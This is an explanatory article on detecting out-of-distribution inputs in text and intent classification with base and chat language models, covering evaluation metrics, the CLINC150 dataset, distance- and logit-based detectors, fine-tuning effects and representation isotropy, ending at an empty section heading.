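# Out-of-distribution detection for text classification with chat-based language models, and how the prompt affects it

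## What does "out of distribution" mean when the classifier is a chat model?

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that fit none of them, so that the system can decline the input, ask a clarifying question or hand it to a person. Suppose a bank's assistant sorts requests into three classes: "transfer money", "pay a bill" and "report a lost card". A customer types "What is in my bank accounts?" None of the classes fits, but a classifier without OOD detection must still return one. It will probably return "transfer money", and the assistant will then ask the customer how much she wants to send.

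Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, start from nearly the same case, a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one and gives an unrelated reply. Intent classification means sorting requests by what the user wants. Larson and colleagues expect unsupported requests in any deployed system, because most users do not know exactly what it supports. They also point out that a customer whose request is wrongly rejected sees a fallback message and can try again, while one whose request is wrongly accepted gets an answer to a question she did not ask, or the system performs the wrong action.

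The classifier's own uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because its probabilities cover only the listed classes and add up to one whatever the input is. Some class therefore always gets the highest probability, often by a wide margin. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to what it calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same source as its training examples. The survey's formal version of the task drops this assumption. The training data has classes 1 to K, and the test data adds class K+1 for everything new. A good system sorts inputs from the first K classes correctly and also detects those from the extra class.

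### New classes and new kinds of text

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and the kind of text that the classifier was set up for. It is OOD if it belongs to none of those classes, or if it comes from a different kind of text. That "or" joins two rather different situations, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives a precise way to separate them. Split the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the class $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not:

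$$p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s), \qquad p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b).$$

In a film review, the words of praise are semantic features, and the mentions of actors and scenes are background features. In semantic shift, the semantic features change, typically because a new class appears. In background shift, the classes stay the same but the surrounding text changes, as when a sentiment classifier built on film reviews receives book reviews. A classifier's probability for a class depends only on the semantic features, because the background terms cancel, so a detector that uses only those probabilities cannot, in principle, detect background shift.

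Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how far away they are. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use "near-OOD" for text from the same domain with an unlisted class, and "far-OOD" for text from another domain altogether. Their near-OOD example is the customer above: transfer requests are ID and balance requests are OOD. For far-OOD they set a sentence from a film-review dataset against "Who was the first American in space?" The two vocabularies fit together roughly like this, for the bank's assistant:

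| | Same kind of text | Different kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Listed class | ID: "I would like to make a transfer." | Background shift: the same request, buried in a long formal letter |
| Unlisted class | Near-OOD, semantic shift: "What is in my bank accounts?" | Far-OOD, usually both shifts: "Who was the first American in space?" |

Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, and a deployed assistant probably receives them more often. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* does not test inputs from a different task, because users of a banking assistant mostly know that it is a banking assistant. Far-OOD benchmarks, which often take one dataset as ID and an unrelated dataset as OOD, therefore test a real but fairly easy problem.

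The contentious case is the top right cell of the table, where a detector might flag a valid request because it is oddly worded. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* reports an example where flagging would be a mistake. After training on short film reviews, RoBERTa, an encoder (a language model that turns text into vectors and does not write), reached 93.8% accuracy on reviews of that kind and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. But a detector that used text probabilities from GPT-2, a small generative model, separated the two sets almost perfectly, so it would have rejected inputs that the classifier handled well.

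Intent data shows the same problem more sharply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, took a dataset of 77 banking intents, declared 38 of them supported, and tested a detector that measures an input's distance from the supported examples inside a language model. They tried it on requests from the other 39 intents and, separately, on 500 paraphrases of supported requests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.70 on the unsupported intents and 1.00 on the paraphrases. So it was far better at noticing a rewording that the assistant should accept than a request that it should refuse. (Another language model wrote the paraphrases, so part of what the detector picked up may have been machine-written style.)

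*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey mainly about images, offers a rule for such cases by defining OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most classification tasks, that means only inputs from new classes, but for a medical classifier it can include any unfamiliar kind of input, because the operator prefers a refusal to a guess. The bank has to decide which inputs to count as OOD, because the text alone doesn't determine this.

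### Which distribution?

The word "distribution" originally referred to the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still defines OOD detection this way, as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution. This definition works for a classifier trained on 15,000 labelled requests, because anyone can open the dataset and see what is in it.

This definition stops working for a large language model, which is trained on an enormous corpus whose contents the developer often does not publish. Models that handle images have the same problem. *Continual Learning with Foundation Models* (2022) leaves CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, out of its comparison of ID and OOD tasks because the researchers did not know exactly what CLIP had been trained on. *Contextures* (2025) goes further and argues that pretraining sets are now so large that a test sample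 is very unlikely to be missing from them. The argument rests on size rather than a count, but it is persuasive for a sentence as ordinary as "What is in my bank accounts?", since any large corpus of English surely contains many like it. The customer's question is therefore in-distribution relative to the pretraining corpus, and the definition would give the assistant no reason to turn it away.

For a chat model, "out of distribution" can be defined relative to the classification task rather than the model's training data. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) takes this approach, noting that the usual division into training and test data may not apply to language models. Its definition has a set of known classes $\mathcal{C} = \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}$ and a set of test inputs, but no training set. The system must decide whether each input falls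 outside $\mathcal{C}$ and, if it does not, which class it belongs to. Li and colleagues describe a similar idea in terms of a deployed system's "service scope". For an e-commerce assistant that handles orders and returns, a request for medical advice is OOD no matter how much medical text the underlying model was trained on.

The pretraining corpus still affects how well detection works, even though it no longer determines what counts as OOD. Lang and colleagues note that a model's knowledge stops at a cut-off date while new tasks keep appearing. Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes. A good score on a public test set may partly come from that resemblance, and outsiders usually cannot find out how much.

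If the task defines the boundary between ID and OOD text, the detector needs to get that boundary from labelled examples of ID text, from further training on those examples, or from a written list of classes in the input. Chat models make the last option possible.

### The same request in a base model and a chat model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large corpus. Chat training then turns it into a chat model, which developers often label "chat" or "instruct". *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts of chat training: instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of tasks stated in words, and alignment tuning, which pushes its answers towards human values.

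A base model can receive the request "I would like to make a transfer." with no other text. It is trained to continue with whatever would plausibly come next in a document, perhaps another sentence from the same customer. A class name is not an especially likely continuation, so when Liu and colleagues fine-tune the LLaMA base models, they put the heading "Input" before the sentence and the heading "Output" after it, both as ordinary text, and train the model to continue with the class name.

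A chat model normally receives the request inside a chat template, the fixed marker tokens that separate the parts of a conversation. The input to the bank's assistant begins with a marker that opens the system section. This section contains the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. It might say that the model works for a bank, list the three classes, and ask for the word "none" when no class fits. Another marker opens the user's turn, which contains the customer's sentence, and a last marker opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. Each family of models has its own markers, which the developer used in every example of the chat training.

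So the two models receive the same short sentence in very different contexts. In the base model's bare version, the final token is the full stop after "transfer". In the chat model's version, the final token is a marker, or a line break after one, and it is the same for every customer and request. This matters because many detectors summarise an input by the model's internal vector at its final token, the last-token representation. The bank can also change the full input by rewriting its system prompt, even if what customers type stays the same.

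Comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model on templated text therefore changes both the training and the input. To isolate the effect of chat training, an experimenter would need to give the same text to a base model and the chat model trained from it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues make this comparison, so their figures here illustrate the concepts but do not establish the effect of chat training.

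### Where a detector can read a signal

As a language model processes the customer's sentence, each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A hidden-state detector measures how far the vector for a new request is from those of known ID requests, and flags a distant one as possibly out of distribution. It needs ID examples and access to the model's internals, but the model doesn't have to generate any text. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because a service can reject unsupported requests before generating a full answer.

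The model assigns a score (a logit) to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A probability-based detector may use the score or probability of the top class name, or the probability of the request itself as a piece of text. A class name such as "positive" may consist of two tokens, which complicates the first method, so Liu and colleagues use only the first token of each name and rename classes that share a first token.

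The last place to look for a signal is the written answer. In prompted detection, someone asks the model whether the request fits any listed class and reads the reply. Xu and Ding divide the procedure into filling a template with the instructions and the input, letting the model generate text, and parsing the verdict from that text. This needs no access to internals, so it works with a model that can only be reached through a company's interface. But a bare "none" is a decision without a score, so the bank has no threshold to move if it wants slightly stricter detection. Chat training affects all of these signals, though there is no reason to expect it to affect them equally.

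### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores each input, with higher scores for inputs that look more ID, and the system accepts any input that scores at or above a threshold. Four ID requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Three OOD requests score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of one group accepted against the share of the other as the threshold moves. Its meaning is simpler than its name. As *In or Out?* (2023) defines it, it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half:

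$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{ID}} > s_{\text{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{ID}} = s_{\text{OOD}}).$$

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that AUROC can be estimated as the fraction of pairs, each with one ID and one OOD input, that the score orders correctly. Here there are twelve pairs. The ID scores 0.9 and 0.8 are higher than all three OOD scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are lower than 0.7 but higher than the other two. Ten of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

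AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID requests, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. The system then accepts the OOD request at 0.7 and rejects the other two, so FPR95 is one in three.

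The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liu and colleagues detected unlisted banking intents using distances inside the base model LLaMA-7B, with no fine-tuning. Their detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.896, but it accepted 57% of the unlisted requests at the 95% threshold.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers use two opposite versions of FPR95 and cite one another without saying which they mean. The other version sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and measures the share of ID inputs rejected. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* computes its false alarm rate that way. On the scores above, catching all three OOD requests means rejecting everything up to 0.7, including two of the four ID requests, so the result is one half, compared with one third under the first version.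 AUROC is the same whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or ID inputs.

Neither number depends on how common OOD requests are, but a deployer has to take that into account. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 100 of 10,000 requests are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of one third catches about 67 of them and rejects 495 valid requests. Nearly nine in ten of the requests it rejects are therefore ones the bank supports.

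### CLINC150

Much of the evidence on intents comes from one dataset, CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues built because earlier datasets had no queries outside their class lists. It has 22,500 in-scope queries covering 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The intents are split evenly across ten domains, such as banking, travel and small talk. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, and 1,000 of the out-of-scope queries are for testing.

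The dataset is useful because of its out-of-scope queries. Paid crowd workers wrote them in the same style as the rest. Some were accidental, when a query meant for one intent matched none of the 150. Others came from prompts on topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, though only about 69% of the queries written to be out of scope actually were. The difference can be small: "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. When Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, another encoder, with 100 out-of-scope queries as an extra class, it classified 96.9% of in-scope queries correctly and detected 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The highest out-of-scope detection rate for any system they tried was 66%, with more of those queries in the training data.

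Tests on CLINC150 differ in which intents count as ID and which queries count as OOD, and two scores are comparable only if both match. Some researchers use the full list of intents and the dataset's own out-of-scope queries. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) also tests a single domain of 15 intents against the same out-of-scope queries. Liu and colleagues ignore those queries and split a domain in half, so that some banking intents are ID and the rest are OOD. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues use travel as ID and banking as OOD, which is much easier than telling one banking intent from another. Banking77, the source of the 77 intents in Li and colleagues' paraphrase test, allows only within-domain splits. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026)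 lists it at 13,083 queries, all from banking.

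## How do detectors built for base models work, and how well?

Before large language models became common, researchers usually detected OOD text by fine-tuning an encoder as a classifier and computing a score from it. Liu and colleagues applied four of these scores to the LLaMA base models. Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance use hidden states, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy use the class logits. In the versions below, a higher score means the input looks more ID. None of the detectors needs OOD examples.

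### Distance from known requests

For both distance detectors, the bank runs its ID examples through the model once and stores a vector for each. When a new request arrives, the model produces a vector $z$ for it, and the detector compares $z$ with the stored vectors.

For Mahalanobis distance, the bank first averages the stored vectors of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. It then computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the examples spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by its spread, and with a minus sign so that nearby requests score higher:

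$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the "transfer money" class has its mean at (4, 0), and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 0.25). A new request at (8, 0) is 4 from the mean in Euclidean distance, and one at (4, 2) is 2 from it. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are $4^2/4 = 4$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The detector treats (4, 2) as the more suspicious request because valid transfer requests vary much less in the second coordinate than in the first.

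Cosine distance uses only the angle between vectors. Its score is the highest cosine similarity between the new vector and any stored ID vector $z_i$:

$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}.$$

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the bank has stored an example at (4, 0), the request at (8, 0) gets a similarity of 1 and the one at (4, 2) gets 0.89, so the two detectors rank these requests in the same order. They disagree about a request at (12, 0). It lies in the same direction as the stored example, so cosine distance accepts it, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16, the same as for (4, 2).

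A similar method, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), scales every vector to length 1 and scores a request by its Euclidean distance to the k-th closest stored example. With k = 1, it ranks requests exactly as cosine distance does.

Mahalanobis distance can adapt to the shape of the data, but it needs enough data to estimate that shape, whereas cosine distance requires no estimation. A LLaMA-7B vector has 4,096 coordinates, but half of a CLINC150 domain has only about 150 validation queries. With so few examples, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the software has to use an approximate one.

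### Class scores

A classifier gives each class $c$ a logit $f_c$. MSP turns the logits into probabilities and takes the largest, while energy adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c}.$$

Suppose the bank's assistant had only two classes, and one request got the logits (5, 1) while another got (1, −3). MSP would be 0.982 for both, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 each time. The energy scores would be 5.02 and 1.02. If the second request came from the customer asking about her balance, the bank might catch it using energy, but not using MSP.

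This works only if ID requests get higher logits overall. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee that, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. ID requests often do get higher logits in practice, but this depends on the kind of OOD text. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. With news headlines as ID and film-review sentences as OOD, energy had an AUROC of 0.93 and MSP had 0.84. Under background shift, with film reviews as ID and business reviews as OOD, energy had 0.75 and MSP had 0.76. KNN, which uses hidden states, had 0.98 in the same test.

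### Fitting the detectors to a model without a classifier

All four formulas require either one vector for the whole text or one logit per class. An encoder with a classifier on top produces both. The vector comes from a special token at the start of the input, and it can include information from the entire text because an encoder processes text in both directions. A base model such as LLaMA has no such token and no classifier. It has only a language-model head, the final layer that gives a logit to every token in the vocabulary.

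Liu and colleagues therefore used the last-token representation. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, explain why this is the natural choice: a model of this type computes each token's state from that token and the ones before it, so only the final position has information about the whole input. (It also has information about any instructions or headings around the request, so a change of wording there can move the vector.)

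Liu and colleagues keep only the first token of each class name, so the bank would use only the logits for the tokens that begin "transfer", "pay" and "report". The energy score is then the log-sum-exponential of these three logits. For MSP, they describe selecting the probabilities of these tokens, which suggests that the probabilities come from a softmax over the full vocabulary. If so, the three class probabilities can add up to much less than one, because most of the probability can go to words that aren't class names.

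A weakness of this setup is that the template contains only the headings "Input" and "Output" around the request and doesn't list the classes. Nothing in the input indicates that "transfer" is a permitted answer and "Thank you" is not, so the class logits of a base model that hasn't been fine-tuned may have little to do with the classification task. Its hidden states may still represent the request's topic well.

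### RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning

Researchers used to fine-tune a model on the ID data before using it for detection, because they assumed this would make it represent that data better. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether distance detectors need this step. They compared RoBERTa-base as released, using the first token's vector from the next-to-last layer, with copies they had fine-tuned on the ID data for ten epochs. Some copies were trained with an ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), some were first pretrained further on the task's text, and some were trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the rest apart.

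"Zero-shot" detection here means only that the model's weights are not fine-tuned. The detector still uses in-distribution (ID) examples, and Mahalanobis distance also uses their labels.

Seven of their nine tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, as the ID dataset and text from another source as OOD. The table shows one of these, a test where the source of the reviews changes, and a test where the listed and unlisted classes come from the same news dataset. Each cell gives the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, then for KNN.

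| ID text | OOD text | RoBERTa as released | After cross-entropy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE, a set of sentence pairs | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.945 / 0.922 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.996 / 0.967 | 0.893 / 0.865 |
| Some news classes | Other news classes | 0.550 / 0.816 | 0.877 / 0.925 |

Without fine-tuning, both detectors scored a perfect 1.000 at separating six of the seven OOD sources from the newsgroup posts, and 0.99 on the seventh. Fine-tuning made all of these results worse, but it improved detection of unlisted news classes, where the released model did badly and Mahalanobis distance was barely above chance.

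The arrangement of the vectors explains both changes. In the released model, the average vectors of the 20 newsgroup topics were only 1.5 degrees apart. The posts formed one tight cluster and text from another source formed a separate one, which made it easy to detect. After a single pass of cross-entropy fine-tuning, the topic averages were about 91 degrees apart and the ID cluster had split into 20 smaller ones. Text from another source then tended to fall between these clusters, closer to some ID cluster than before. Text from an unlisted news class starts inside the single large news cluster, where distance detectors can hardly distinguish it, and fine-tuning opens some gaps. The released model's nearly identical class means probably also explain why Mahalanobis distance, which relies on them, did so much worse than KNN there.

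Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. In the test on sentence pairs, the model with extra pretraining had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten. They also tried training only a classifier on top of the unchanged model, which preserves the original vectors. That classifier reached 61% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. So a deployer who wants RoBERTa to classify well has to accept some change to the vectors. Whether that change helps detection depends on which OOD requests the deployer expects.

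### The LLaMA base models

Liu and colleagues repeated much of this with LLaMA models of 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B). Their far-OOD tests used SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID data and several unrelated datasets as OOD data. Their near-OOD tests used the split banking and travel domains of CLINC150. The table gives some of their AUROC results.

| Test and detector | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B | 7B, fine-tuned |
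|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far-OOD), cosine | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| SST-2 (far-OOD), MSP | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.947 |
| SST-2 (far-OOD), energy | 0.368 | 0.571 | 0.651 | 0.544 | 0.961 |
| Banking (near-OOD), cosine | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Banking (near-OOD), MSP | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 | 0.936 |

Without fine-tuning, cosine and Mahalanobis distance were both nearly perfect on far-OOD text at every size. The class scores were erratic. An energy AUROC of 0.368 is worse than chance, which means that the unrelated text usually scored higher than the film-review sentences. Reversing the score would have given 0.632, but the bank would need OOD examples to know that, and these detectors are supposed to work without them. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, neither MSP nor energy got above 0.63 at any size. Liu and colleagues attribute this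 to the untuned model's difficulty in producing class names at all, which is to be expected when the template never mentions the classes.

On banking intents, the results improved with model size, mostly between 30B and 65B. Cosine distance improved by 0.019 from 7B to 30B and by 0.046 from 30B to 65B. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.896 at 7B and 0.895 at 30B, and improved only at 65B. Liu and colleagues describe the increase at 65B as a dramatic surge. Four models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule about size. One CLINC150 domain also has only 450 test queries in the standard split, so differences of about 0.01 could easily be noise. The increase at 65B is larger than that and also appeared in the travel domain.

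Fine-tuning helped more than size did. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This raised the 7B model's cosine AUROC on banking from 0.891 to 0.964, slightly above that of the untuned 65B model. MSP improved more, from 0.720 to 0.936, presumably because the model had learned which words were the answers. Fine-tuning also lowered the FPR95 of cosine distance from 59% to 15%, so the detector would still accept about one in seven requests that the bank doesn't support.

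Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of ID examples per class. With one example per class, cosine distance on the fine-tuned 7B model still had an AUROC of 0.905 on banking, but Mahalanobis distance fell to exactly 0.5 because each example is its own class mean, which leaves no spread to measure. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.863 with five examples and 0.937 with ten, compared with 0.962 and 0.968 for cosine distance. A service with only a few labelled requests per intent therefore has good reason to prefer cosine distance, though the choice matters little once it has plenty.

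Storing the 7B model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory, lowered the cosine AUROC on SST-2 from 0.990 to 0.960. Storing them in 16 bits made almost no difference.

### Generative and discriminative fine-tuning

LLaMA's improvement seems to conflict with the RoBERTa results, where fine-tuning damaged far-OOD detection, but the two groups also fine-tuned their models differently. Uppaal and colleagues used discriminative fine-tuning, in which they put a new classifier on top of the encoder and trained both to pick the right class. For their main results, Liu and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, in which they kept LLaMA's language-model head and trained the model to continue the text with the class name, computing the loss only on the name's tokens.

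To compare generative with discriminative fine-tuning, they also replaced LLaMA's head with a classifier and fine-tuned the model on SST-2. All four detectors did worse than after generative fine-tuning, and the gap was widest for the distance detectors, which declined as training went on. Because the underlying model is the same in both cases, this suggests that the training objective, rather than something specific to encoders, causes much of the damage that Uppaal and colleagues found.

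Liu and colleagues' plots of the vectors suggest how this happens. Generative fine-tuning also separates the ID text into class clusters, but the OOD text stays outside them. A plausible reason is that a new classifier starts from random weights, so training has to rearrange the hidden states to suit it, whereas the language-model head already works with the existing hidden states. Neither study tested this explanation.

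The comparison covers only one ID dataset with two classes, and the untuned model already scored 0.99 there, so fine-tuning had almost no room to improve detection and much more room to harm it. Generative fine-tuning can also overfit. Liu and colleagues saw detection get worse with long training in some far-OOD tests, mainly for MSP and energy. For near-OOD requests, both kinds of fine-tuning have improved detection where researchers tried them, though on different models and datasets.

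### Are far-OOD test sets too easy?

With distance detectors, far-OOD tests are mostly too easy to help anyone choose between models. The untuned LLaMA models all had cosine AUROCs between 0.990 and 0.999 on far-OOD text, even though the largest has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B both scored 0.998, although RoBERTa-large is around twenty times smaller.

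A high score on such a test is also weak evidence of how well a detector handles near-OOD requests. In the clearest example, from Uppaal and colleagues, the same released RoBERTa model with the same Mahalanobis detector scored 1.000 on six unrelated datasets and 0.550 on unlisted news classes. A bank that looked only at the first score could deploy a detector that is barely better than chance on the OOD requests it is most likely to receive.

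Some OOD texts may be easy to detect partly because of features unrelated to meaning, such as length. The headlines that Baran and colleagues used as ID data average about 10 words. Their OOD data include full film reviews, which average about 231 words, and film-review sentences from SST-2, which average between 9 and 10. Although both OOD sets are about films, every detector but one did better on the full reviews. KNN scored 0.998 on the reviews and 0.964 on the sentences, while MSP scored 0.966 and 0.842. Baran and colleagues suspect that the SST-2 sentences were harder because they are short. It may also be that the full reviews were too easy because they are so much longer than the ID headlines.

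The newsgroup tests fit this suspicion. Newsgroup posts are typically a few hundred words long, whereas most of Uppaal and colleagues' OOD sets are single sentences, headlines or short passages. Their only set with long texts, full film reviews, was also the only one on which the released model fell short of a perfect score. One pair of datasets isn't proof, but an experimenter could settle the question fairly easily by cutting all texts to the same length.

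Baran and colleagues found another weakness by building fake headlines from words drawn at random from the real headlines in each category. A person would see at once that these are nonsense, but when the words came from the listed categories, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. On text in foreign languages, six of the eight detectors scored 0.95 or more. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned encoders still treat a text largely as a bag of words. A far-OOD dataset almost always has a different vocabulary from the ID data, so it can't reveal this weakness.

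Far-OOD tests are still useful for catching detectors that don't work at all. They showed that the energy score fails on untuned LLaMA. In Baran and colleagues' benchmark, they also showed that DICE, a detector that discards some of the classifier's weights, did poorly on long film reviews, scoring 0.77 where most others scored above 0.9. A deployer can reasonably require a score near 1 on far-OOD tests, then choose between detectors by how well they detect unlisted intents from the same domain. The test should also include valid requests in unusual wording, because Li and colleagues' distance detector readily flagged paraphrases.

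### Does isotropy explain the results?

To explain why cosine distance works well, Liu and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors of different texts. Vectors are isotropic if they point in all directions about equally, and anisotropic if they crowd into a narrow cone. An average near 0 is consistent with isotropy but doesn't prove it, and an average near 1 means the cone is very narrow. On CLINC150, the average was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large. Liu and colleagues conclude that large language models have isotropic representations, so the angles between their vectors carry information that is missing in RoBERTa.

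Even taken at face value, an average cosine similarity of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees between typical texts. LLaMA-7B is therefore less anisotropic than RoBERTa, but not isotropic.

The larger problem is that some of their own results don't fit the explanation. RoBERTa-large has the narrow cone and still scored 0.998 with cosine distance when 20 Newsgroups was the ID dataset, though that test may be too easy to reveal the problem. If crowded angles were the main trouble, cosine distance should also suffer the most. On banking intents, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 0.793 with cosine distance and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 0.964, but the gap was wider with MSP, at 0.670 and 0.936, and MSP doesn't compare angles between texts. Fine-tuning also changes the geometry a great deal. Uppaal and colleagues found a jump from 1.5 to 91 degrees, so a cone in the released model may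 not remain in the fine-tuned one. LLaMA-7B is much larger and had far more pretraining, and either difference could explain its better results with both kinds of detector.

Cosine distance can work even inside a narrow cone. Suppose the bank has stored an ID request at (1, 0). A new valid request is at (1, 0.2) and an OOD request is at (0, 1), so their similarities to the stored request are 0.98 and 0. If every vector gets a third coordinate of 20, all three point in almost the same direction, and the similarities become 0.99995 and 0.9975. The set is now extremely anisotropic by the average-cosine measure, but the valid request still ranks above the OOD one, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

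Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made this argument more generally. They found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions are responsible for most of the high average similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. If such a dimension has roughly the same large value for every token, it raises the average but leaves the differences between pairs intact. If it also varies a lot, it can outweigh all the other dimensions. RoBERTa has some dimensions of this second, harmful kind. When they removed the five dominant dimensions from its final layer, the new similarities explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. Anisotropy may well hurt cosine distance in RoBERTa, but an experimenter can't determine whether it does from the average similarity alone. They recommend rescaling each dimension by its mean and spread before comparing vectors. Mahalanobis distance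 includes a similar correction through the covariance matrix.

### Later measurements of language-model geometry

Evidence has weakened the broader claim that large language models as a group are isotropic. Schulte and Rügamer fed 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text to three base models and measured the cosine similarity between the last-token representations of different passages. The average was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but about 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B. All three are base models of similar size, so size and type of training alone don't determine how isotropic a model is.

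*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 base models on sentences in ten languages. At middle depth the average similarity was above 0.85, and it reached 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, before dropping sharply in the last two layers. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* also tested OPT-6.7B, and cosine distance scored 0.983 with it on the SST-2 test without any fine-tuning. The two measurements come from different layers and texts, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues outright, but they make it hard to argue that a good cosine detector needs an isotropic model.

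The choice of layer seems to explain much of the disagreement. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found that anisotropy in decoders, the family that includes LLaMA, follows a bell-shaped curve from the first layer to the last, so measurements at the last layer will be lower than those in the middle. In encoders it is about even throughout. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models are isotropic and trace this to the final layer norm, a step that rescales the vectors just before the output. This is hard to reconcile with Schulte and Rügamer's 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B unless the two groups measured at different points in the model. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) had argued the opposite, that anisotropy may come from the attention mechanism itself, because it also appears in models of images, audio and individual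 characters.

Two models can also have the same average similarity but differ greatly in how many dimensions their variance covers. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both average 0.99, but Holmström and colleagues needed only two dimensions to capture 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 to capture the same share in OPT-6.7B. The two models' covariance matrices would be very different, so there is no reason to expect Mahalanobis distance to behave the same way in both.

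It is unclear whether isotropy helps detection. Distance detectors depend on clusters, since they assume that ID texts lie close together. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews work which found that a fully isotropic space is not always compatible with clusters, and that several common measures of isotropy are unreliable. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) also questions the benefit of making a transformer's vectors more isotropic, and suggests that the space may already be isotropic within small regions.

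### What has changed since the two studies

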